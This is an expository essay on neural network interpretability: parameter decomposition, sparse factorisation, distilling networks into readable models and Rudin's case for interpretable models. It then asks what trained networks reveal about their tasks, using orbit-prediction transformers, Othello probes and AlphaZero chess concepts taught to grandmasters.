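For the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (3, 3). If we split the layer by column, both components contribute to that output. If we split it by use, the first component produces (3, 3) and the second produces (0, 0). For (1, −1), only the second component contributes. The split by use shows that the layer performs two separate operations, even though all four weights are used in both.

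*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that searches for ways to split a network's weights into components. The components have to add up to the original weights, only a few should be active for any input, and each should be simple. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps the few with the largest effects and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own.

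The method penalises the total rank of the active tables to keep components simple. A rank-one table responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output, as both components do in the split by use. Without such a penalty, the whole network could count as one component, and the decomposition would explain nothing.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that this first method required a lot of computing resources and was sensitive to its settings. Each component covers the whole network, so storing one takes as much memory as the network itself. The paper instead uses rank-one components, each covering a single table of weights. For a table of 768 by 3,072 weights, such a component needs 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

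The stochastic method also has a stricter test of whether a component matters. For each input, an auxiliary network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1, and training penalises any change in the final output. A component with an importance of 0 can therefore be scaled to anywhere between off and fully on, while one with an importance of 1 stays unchanged.

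Testing components at random strengths catches a mistake that switching them all off at once would miss. If one component adds 5 to an answer and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the answer unchanged, so both might seem irrelevant even though removing either one alone would change the answer by 5.

### From toy models to language models

Researchers first tried these methods on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods recovered mechanisms that didn't line up with single neurons, heads or layers, and some that worked on features in superposition. The paper extends the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. It splits the model's 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into rank-one pieces. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and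 each token needed 205 on average.

They then measured the model's loss with different pieces switched on. The last column shows how much of the original training run would have been enough to reach the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
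| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

When the model keeps only the important pieces, its perplexity rises from about 15 to 19, and it predicts no better than the original did an eighth of the way through training. It still writes recognisable text, but studying only those pieces means studying a noticeably worse model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for the strengths of the supposedly unimportant pieces that would do the most damage. They trained the decomposition to withstand this kind of attack. After 20 steps of searching, its predictions differed from the original network's by 0.83, in the same units as the loss. After 160 steps, the difference was 25, and the predictions were useless. The researchers argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every possible attack. That seems reasonable, since the worst combination may never arise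 in practice, but it leaves open how much robustness is enough.

Individual pieces were often easy to describe. In the attention tables, a single piece typically spans several heads, and two pieces together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". This is a useful addition to attribution graphs, which hold attention patterns fixed and so can't explain them. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

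They report that their method had a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objective, although their method performed better when the test differed from the training.

Larger models have been difficult. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied Bushnaq and colleagues' method to one weight table in each of three models. To test the resulting pieces, a language model was shown four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 37% of the time for pieces from GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B.

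With Cao and colleagues' own method, the figures were 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own table instead of the whole model's output. It drops the test with random strengths and the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights. Cao and colleagues found that both had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. But without them, the pieces could imitate what the table does even if they aren't parts of it, so they resemble a transcoder's features. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework.

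They also split all 72 attention and MLP tables of GPT-2 small, which gave 442,368 pieces. To study tasks where the model has to name Ann or Bob, they looked for pieces in the heads that earlier researchers had identified. Removing one pair of pieces from a single head's weights largely stopped that head from attending to the repeated name. The method is therefore useful for taking a known circuit apart, but 442,368 pieces are too many for anyone to read through to find out what the model does.

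### Two sparse tables instead of one dense one

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a cheaper method that replaces each table W with a product of two sparse tables:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that takes some of the table's inputs and contributes to some of its outputs. The method minimises the error in the table's output on sample text while limiting the number of nonzero weights. It uses ADMM, the technique ELSA is based on, and doesn't have to train a replacement network.

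On one MLP table in GPT-2 small, this took 16,384 tokens of sample text, compared with about 2 million to train a transcoder to a similar loss. The difference was larger for Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, where 2,048 tokens were enough and the transcoders needed at least 67 million. Each test replaced only one table.

To compare circuits fairly, Yan and colleagues mostly used replacements whose losses differed by no more than 0.001. On GPT-2, their circuits had fewer connections than the transcoder circuits on all four tasks, whether they measured how well a circuit worked alone or how much worse the model did without it. On a task where the model has to continue a range of years with a later year, a sparser version of their replacement needed 12,303 connections, compared with 184,320 for the transcoder. That comparison falls outside the 0.001 limit, because the sparser version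 raised the model's loss by 0.008 and the transcoder raised it by 0.0005.

Much of that 15-fold difference comes from how many connections each unit has. In this table, a transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, so its circuit has 48 features. The sparse units average 768 connections, a fifth as many, so their circuit has about 16 units, a third as many. In the version with the matched loss, the average unit has 1,536 connections, still far too many to check by hand. The advantage was also less clear when the researchers replaced a whole MLP, where transcoders were competitive on several measures.

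There is less evidence that people can understand the units. Yan and colleagues had a language model describe the texts that activated each of six high-ranking units from a circuit for the task about years. Four units responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to punctuation and one to the names of species. Yan and colleagues also say that the units aren't unique, since a different sample text or level of sparsity could produce others.

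Replacing all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 small was harder, because the errors accumulated. The loss was 3.90 at first, and adjusting the nonzero weights reduced it to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, but it was trained on more than 100 times as much text. About 32% of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with about 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' most readable networks, so this result doesn't show that factorization can produce circuits as simple as the one for closing quotation marks.

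### Turning a network into a program

A short program would be a much better result than thousands of pieces. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) produced Python programs from recurrent networks. These networks process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

As a simple example, suppose a network reads a list of zeros and ones and reports whether it has seen an odd number of ones. After training, its hidden state might always be close to −0.98 or 1.03. If we call these values 0 and 1, we can record every possible step:

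| State | Input | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new state is 1 when exactly one of the other two numbers is 1, a rule that can be written in one line of Python. Michaud and colleagues automated both steps. An "integer autoencoder" converts the hidden states to whole numbers, and a search then finds a logical or arithmetic formula that fits the table.

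Their method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. They also asked GPT-4 to write programs for the same tasks, and it solved 30. GPT-4 failed 13 of the 32 that their method solved, so the two together solved 43. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models write much better code, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether this is still a good way to get a program. But the method doesn't depend on programs people have already written, and its output describes what a particular network learned.

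A trained network can be rewritten in readable form when its hidden state takes only a few distinct values and a short formula connects them. Neither condition is likely to hold for a whole language model, whose activations vary continuously in thousands of dimensions. More recent work on language models has had narrower aims. For example, the programs that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained predict only the cases in which a single weight matters.

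### Training a readable student

Distillation avoids the teacher's internals altogether, and the student can be a more readable kind of model. In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used soft decision trees as students. At each branch of a soft tree, an input x goes right with probability

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each leaf at the end of a path holds a fixed probability for every class.

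How easily a person can follow a tree depends on its size. Suppose a soft tree with eight levels of branches classifies handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. It has 255 branches with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights in total. The digit network in which Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets had 266,000 weights. A single path through the tree passes through eight branches, which together use 6,272 weights.

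A decision tree is much easier to read when each test is simple, such as "Is the income above $40,000?" A full tree with 12 levels has 4,095 tests, but a person can follow any one decision in 12 steps. It is much harder to describe in general which applicants the tree rejects, because the answer may be spread over 2,000 paths.

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) uses a different kind of student. The student's first layer turns numbers into yes-or-no answers, such as whether an income is above a threshold. Later layers combine these answers two at a time with operations such as AND and OR, and the last layer counts the votes for each class. During training, the operations produce values between 0 and 1 (AND becomes a × b, for instance), so that small changes to the network have small effects. After training, each unit keeps a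 single operation.

These networks are hard to train because the training signal weakens as it passes back through the layers. Suh and Jha strengthen it with a teacher, an ordinary neural network, by minimising

α T² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) × ordinary loss

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature T makes both sets of probabilities less extreme. If the teacher's scores for two classes are 4 and 0, it gives the first class a probability of 98%. With a temperature of 4, the scores become 1 and 0 and the probability falls to 73%, so the student learns more about the second class.

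Suh and Jha tested this on 20 classification tasks with tabular data, where each example is a row with columns such as age and income. They first tuned a logic network without a teacher, then enlarged the teacher until it did better than that network on validation data, so the teacher's lead is part of the design. Distillation improved the student logic network's accuracy by up to 15%, depending on the dataset, and some students became more accurate than their teachers.

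The logic network had the same form whether it was trained with or without a teacher, so where distillation improved accuracy, the lower accuracy without it was at least partly a training problem. A readable model, like a small dense network, may be able to represent a better solution than ordinary training finds.

However, a readable student explains its teacher only as far as the two agree. A student that outperforms its teacher must give different outputs on some examples, and even where their outputs match, the two may reach them by different steps. Suh and Jha avoid this problem by discarding the teacher after training and using the student in its place.

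### Why not use a readable model from the start?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such an explanation can misdescribe the model, and if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. She recommends models such as small decision trees and scoring systems.

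Rudin argues that a readable model can be as accurate as a less readable one. She says that for many problems with tabular data, many different models are about equally accurate, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one.

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, provide some evidence for this from four financial datasets. They started with a model that is a single equation. For predicting loan defaults, it multiplied 42 features together, each raised to its own power:

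5.91 × (interest received)^1.19 × (last payment)^−0.85 × …

Every part of this equation is visible, but few people could use it to explain a decision. The researchers simplified it in several ways. One version is a rule that uses seven features and keeps only the direction of each effect. They also made scorecards. In their example, an applicant gets 5 points for using a lot of their available credit, 3 for having been employed only a short time and 1 for being young, and the lender flags anyone with 6 or more points.

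Removing features cost almost nothing in predictive performance. The simpler rules could also remain good classifiers while no longer ranking applicants as the original equation did. That is what we would expect if many different models are about equally good. Under certain assumptions about the features, Lumadjeng and colleagues relate the agreement between two rankings to the correlation ρ between their scores:

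τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ

Here τ is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.9 gives a τ of 0.71, so the models would disagree about which of two applicants is riskier in about 14% of pairs, and the lender's choice between these equally accurate models matters for those applicants.

Rudin's reply doesn't hold for every tabular dataset. Suh and Jha note that logic networks trained without a teacher perform worse than ordinary neural networks on several datasets, and that making them larger doesn't reliably fix this. But for a lender or a hospital with tabular data, it makes sense to try a simple model first and measure how much accuracy it loses, if any.

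### Pictures and language

Each column in a loan table already means something to a person, but a single pixel in an image doesn't. Much of an image classifier's work is turning pixels into more meaningful features. A short rule about scales, teeth and legs might recognise an alligator whatever its pose, which a short rule about individual pixels won't do. But another neural network is usually needed to detect the scales, teeth and legs in the picture.

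Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, nevertheless claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They say that their interpretable language models match equivalent opaque ones. They define interpretability for a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to reason, and they require that:

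- The model uses each concept as the user does. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for "size", it must raise the model's score too.
- The concepts determine the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background shouldn't change the answer.
- The model combines concepts in ways that the user can follow, which rules out a rule with a thousand conditions.

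This definition is sensible, and its second condition is strict because it prevents the model from using information that the concepts leave out. But none of the conditions requires the step from pixels or words to concepts to be readable. An opaque network could perform most of that step, as long as its concept scores agreed with the user's. For language, the step could include much of what people want to understand, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

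Barbiero and colleagues also combine an ideal interpretable model with a residual model to give their models the full power of an ordinary network, under conditions meant to protect the interpretable part. It therefore matters how much of the performance depends on the residual. Also, a match with an "equivalent" opaque model compares two models of the same scale, so it could hold for small models and fail for the largest ones, whose abilities are the main reason to accept an opaque model. The result is evidence that the trade-off isn't inevitable under this definition, but not that anyone can build a readable replacement for a leading language model.

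Other claims of interpretability without a loss of accuracy rely on weaker definitions. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, build models of the form

prediction = g(Bx)

where B is a table that selects and combines the inputs, and g is a neural network. Training removes rows and columns of B that the model doesn't need, so a person can see which inputs matter and in what combinations. The model can be as accurate as an ordinary network because B is allowed to leave the inputs unchanged, in which case g is an ordinary network. Tan and colleagues report up to 30% less error, but the comparison is with other methods for selecting inputs. On pictures of digits, their model highlights the strokes that distinguish one digit from another, while what g does with those strokes remains as hard to read as before.

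## Does a network's success explain anything about the task?

A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs shows that the photographs contain enough information to recognise it. A doctor would also like to know which visible signs matter, and a biologist would like to know why. Some researchers doubt that anyone can get such answers from a trained network, because its weights are too complicated to understand. Others think people can learn from a network they don't understand if they have separate evidence that it relies on the right things.

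### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording argue for the pessimistic view in roughly these steps:

1. The code that defines and trains a network fits on a few pages, and people who understand it can adapt it to new problems.
2. Researchers can inspect every trained weight, but they can't say how the weights lead to one move in the game of Go and not another.
3. So far, people have needed a compact description of a system before they felt they understood it.
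4. Some tasks have no compact solution, because they depend on a huge number of separate facts about the world.
5. A network that does such a task well must contain those facts, so there may be no compact account of what it does.

Their example of a compact solution is tic-tac-toe. It has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go seems to need so many rules that nobody knows the number, and any short list leaves out rules that still matter a lot. Recognising objects also takes a lot of knowledge, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns and children often hold them. Nobody could work out these facts from a few general principles.

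Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare a brain or a network to a gas, which physicists can summarise by its temperature and pressure. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from early in life. They suggest that neuroscientists should study how the brain learns, since the rules of learning may be much simpler than the result. They don't claim to have proved any of this, and they accept that people may one day understand an image classifier.

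### Does "hard to compress" mean "impossible to understand"?

The recipe is only short if we leave out the data. A few pages of code won't produce an image classifier without a very large set of labelled pictures, which nobody can summarise on a page. Lillicrap and Kording agree that most of the information comes from the world. Someone can therefore understand the recipe, and know why training finds some solution, without knowing which solution it finds.

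The last step is the weakest, because an explanation can be long and still be readable. A telephone directory with a million entries is hard to compress, but anyone can understand it because it lists names in alphabetical order with a number beside each. A network that can answer questions about balloons might have a similar explanation, with a short procedure for recalling facts and a long list of the facts. Nobody has such an explanation for a large network.

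A short description can also be unreadable, as a zip file is. Lillicrap and Kording report a limit of roughly 100,000 parameters for compressed image classifiers. That is a limit on how small a network can be, so we can infer little from it about how long a description in terms of scales, teeth and legs would be.

The number of weights is a poor guide too, as the clock-arithmetic network showed. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network with 5,000 linear units. If every unit connects to every other, it has about 25 million weights. But the pattern of connections confines the activity to six dimensions, so six numbers can describe the activity of all 5,000 units at any moment.

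Training can make a network simpler. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's internal complexity typically falls during grokking, the delayed improvement on new examples. Researchers measure complexity by the length of the shortest description of the network, or by a proxy for that length.

These examples mostly involve tasks with a short solution, and Lillicrap and Kording are mainly concerned with tasks that have none. They are probably right that no account of a large language model could be complete, short and readable. But there could still be a long account that people can consult one part at a time, or a short account of one ability.

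### Learning from a network nobody understands

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else. Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of people live on a grid, and each person wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be their own type. Someone with two similar neighbours out of eight has only 25%, so they move to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the grid becomes segregated.

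Schelling's model shows that fairly mild preferences could produce segregation, whether it is run on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard. Claiming that they did so in a real city requires evidence about what people there prefer and why they move. Such evidence came only years later, and it was limited. Sullivan calls the lack of this evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than a model's opacity does.

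She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** The network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white patients in the training pictures.
- **Deep Patient.** This network predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records, and improved accuracy by 15%. It did badly on a common form of diabetes, possibly because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. That suggests it relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which don't cause disease.
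- **Sexual orientation.** Given five photographs of each of two people, one gay and one straight, the network could tell which was which in 91% of cases for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which the theory doesn't explain.

Critics reply that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. They argue that if understanding something means being able to explain it, then our poor understanding of a network does limit what we can learn with it.

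They have a point. Suppose the skin cancer network detects a sign of cancer that doctors don't know about. Doctors would have to study the network to find out what the sign is before they could test whether it is real. Sullivan partly agrees. She thinks modellers need some general knowledge of what a network relies on, which they can get from maps of the parts of a picture that most affected its answer. Such a map can reveal, for instance, that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. So opacity can itself be a reason the link is uncertain.

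In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that more transparency is necessary when the risks of being wrong are greater. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its mechanism. Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses is a classic example, because it predicts where a planet will be without explaining why.

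### Do image classifiers explain human vision?

Some neuroscientists use image classifiers as models of the brain. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects were unusually good at predicting the activity of cells in a monkey's visual cortex. To make such a prediction, researchers show the same pictures to the monkey and the network, fit a linear probe that predicts each cell's response from the network's activations, and test it on new pictures. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the cells' responses better, which suggests that the task pushes brains and networks towards similar solutions.

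In 2023 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that a network can predict a cell's responses well while using a different mechanism from the cell's. Suppose a cell responds to round objects and a network detects only red ones. If every round object in the pictures is a red apple, and nothing else is red, the network predicts the cell's responses perfectly. A green apple would reveal the difference, but a random sample of similar pictures would not include one.

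Bowers and colleagues pointed to experiments in which networks and people behave very differently. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues put the texture of elephant skin on a picture of a cat, standard classifiers tended to answer "elephant", while people saw a cat. Changes too small for people to notice can also alter a network's answer. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to put more weight on controlled experiments, which vary one property at a time, and less on predicting responses to collections of pictures.

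Several groups published replies. One reply was that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so a failed test counts against a particular network, not the whole approach. Researchers can change the training and try again, as Geirhos and colleagues had already done by training a classifier on pictures with scrambled textures, which made it rely more on shape. Defenders also argued that any rival theory should have to predict responses to arbitrary pictures, and that researchers could add psychological experiments to the shared tests.

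The replies give good reasons to keep using networks as models, but they don't answer the objection about prediction. Shape, colour and texture are correlated in most photographs, so we can't tell from a high prediction score which of them both the cell and the network respond to. Two networks can also produce the same image with very different internal organisation, and the evidence that different models converge on similar representations is still weak.

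### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Researchers disagree about how the brain recognises objects, so it is hard to say whether a network does it the same way. Networks are easier to test on physics, where the right answer is known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of up to ten planets and their star at regular intervals and had to predict the next positions.

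The transformer's predictions explained over 99.99% of the variance. A high figure is easy to reach because planets don't move far between observations. Based on the paper's error figures, simply repeating a planet's last position would explain about 99.8% of the variation within an orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this simple guess's, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

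Isaac Newton's law of gravity says that the force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the transformer had learned something like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces. They showed it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits from our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

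They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even depend on distance. As a control, they used a simple method that looked up the most similar known cases by mass, position and velocity. Its predictions led to the correct law in all five samples.

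But the control had an advantage because it received the masses directly. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit if the star is much heavier, so the transformer could hardly infer the mass from the positions and had to rely on the two known forces it received for each test system. This disadvantage could explain some of the strange formulas, but not the poor results on our solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter. The transformer also failed when the researchers used pairs of bodies with more similar masses.

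Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small version of the test, with ten known forces for each of five orbits. Most of the models' predictions were poor too. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models might do better.

### Knowing enough of the board

The forces were one part of a more general test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. It asks what a network treats as similar when it has to learn something new from a few examples. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled sequences, and measured two things:

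- how often it gave two sequences the same label when they led to the same board
- how often it gave them different labels when they led to different boards

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess. A network that labels every input 1 does perfectly on the first score but fails on the second, so both are necessary.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on two measures of whether it treated the board as what matters. The same transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play legally had not made it treat the board that way. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got some squares wrong but still drew a board with the right legal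 moves, which were all it had needed for its original task.

The same paper also reports a more favourable result. When the task was to say whether black or white had more pieces, the transformer with Othello training was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without. So it had learned a good deal about the board. Random labels are a harsh test of what it learned, because a few wrong squares can make a network confuse two similar boards but seldom change which side has more pieces.

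### Kepler or Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the orbit transformer failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, with a random starting vector. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for distant bins. A linear probe on the trained token vectors explained only 86% of the variance in the true coordinates. A network that represents positions this badly will struggle to calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

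Liu and colleagues gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. According to Newton, two are enough:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where the star's gravity gives it an acceleration of 1. With a time step of 0.2, its previous position might be (0.98, −0.20) and its current one (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20). Gravity adds −1 × 0.2² = −0.04 to the first coordinate, so the planet moves to (0.98, 0.20) and stays on the circle.

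The table shows how much of the variance linear probes could explain.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Given two past positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly. Given 100, it seems to have fitted an ellipse to them and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. The network with the longer history also made better predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment, the more successful network had the poorer representation of the force.

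These probes can't show that either network used what it represented. The task was also easier than the one Vafa and colleagues set, because every star had the same mass. If the masses vary, two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls on it, so a network limited to two positions couldn't have solved the original task.

### Recovering the law with some help

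Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did get Newton's law out of a trained network. They used 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For each body i, their network calculated

accelerationᵢ = (sum of f over all other bodies) / vᵢ

where f is a small neural network that takes in the displacement between two bodies, and vᵢ is a number that training sets for each body. Once the network could predict accelerations to within about 0.2% by their relative squared error, the researchers used symbolic regression to find a formula for f. The search tried over 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the same form as Newton's law.

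The formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The values of vᵢ also matched the true masses to within about 9% on average, and to within 1.6% after the researchers replaced f with the formula and retrained the values. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others, such as small moons, because the data contain little information about their masses.

Lemos and colleagues had already built in a lot of physics. The equation above assumes that forces act between pairs of bodies, that they add up, and that acceleration is force divided by mass, which is Newton's second law. The network also had to make the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, which is Newton's third law. The researchers rotated the data at random so that no direction would be special, and supplied distances on a logarithmic scale. The positions came from a NASA system that itself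 relies on calculations with gravity.

The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass, along with the masses themselves. That is a real result, and Lemos and colleagues say that the method requires such assumptions. They could read a law of force from the network because they had designed one part of it to represent a force. The orbit transformer has no such part, so a researcher would first have to find where it represents force, if it does at all.

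### Teaching grandmasters

The researchers who studied planets already knew what they hoped to find. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead looked for ideas that people might not know yet. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that represent a concept, using as few nonzero entries as possible. They kept a direction only if it contained information specific to AlphaZero's games rather than human games, and if another network could learn the concept from examples. They picked positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters as puzzles. The players first solved some puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and finally tried new puzzles on the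 same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in total | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 36 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 36 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 48 | 38% | 44% |

Judging from the percentages, each player attempted 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. Together they got about 13 of 52 right before and 24 after. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. An answer counted as right if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and the players sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but played another.

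The study had no control group, so the later puzzles may have been easier or the players may have improved with practice. They might also have learned as much from AlphaZero's moves in difficult positions chosen without searching for concepts. A better test would compare puzzles chosen to teach a concept with puzzles chosen only for their difficulty.

The players' comments suggest that they learned something specific. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the position around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still come out ahead. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster agreed that this was clever. Chess players can check such an idea by working through the moves, which makes Sullivan's link much easier to establish than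 it is in medicine. But the players learned the idea from examples, without anyone having to put it into words.

### What success establishes by itself

If a network performs well on new cases, the inputs contain enough information to do the task in cases like those. This can be a valuable discovery. Before Deep Patient, for instance, it wasn't obvious that one model could predict so many diseases from medical records.

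Pruning can also help explain a task, because a small network that performs well puts an upper limit on how complicated the solution has to be. Frankle and Carbin's digit reader still worked with 3.6% of its 266,000 weights, so about 9,600 weights are enough to read those digits that well. Far fewer might be enough, and knowing how many are needed wouldn't explain what they do.

Any stronger claim needs other evidence. Researchers need an intervention, such as steering, to show that a network relies on some property. They also need evidence from the brain or the outside world to show that it works the same way.

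Researchers also need to test cases where the possible explanations make different predictions. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet in their main data follows an ellipse around its star. A network that fits ellipses can predict these orbits as well as one that calculates forces. If a second planet were heavy enough to pull the first off its ellipse, only the network that calculates forces could be expected to keep predicting correctly.
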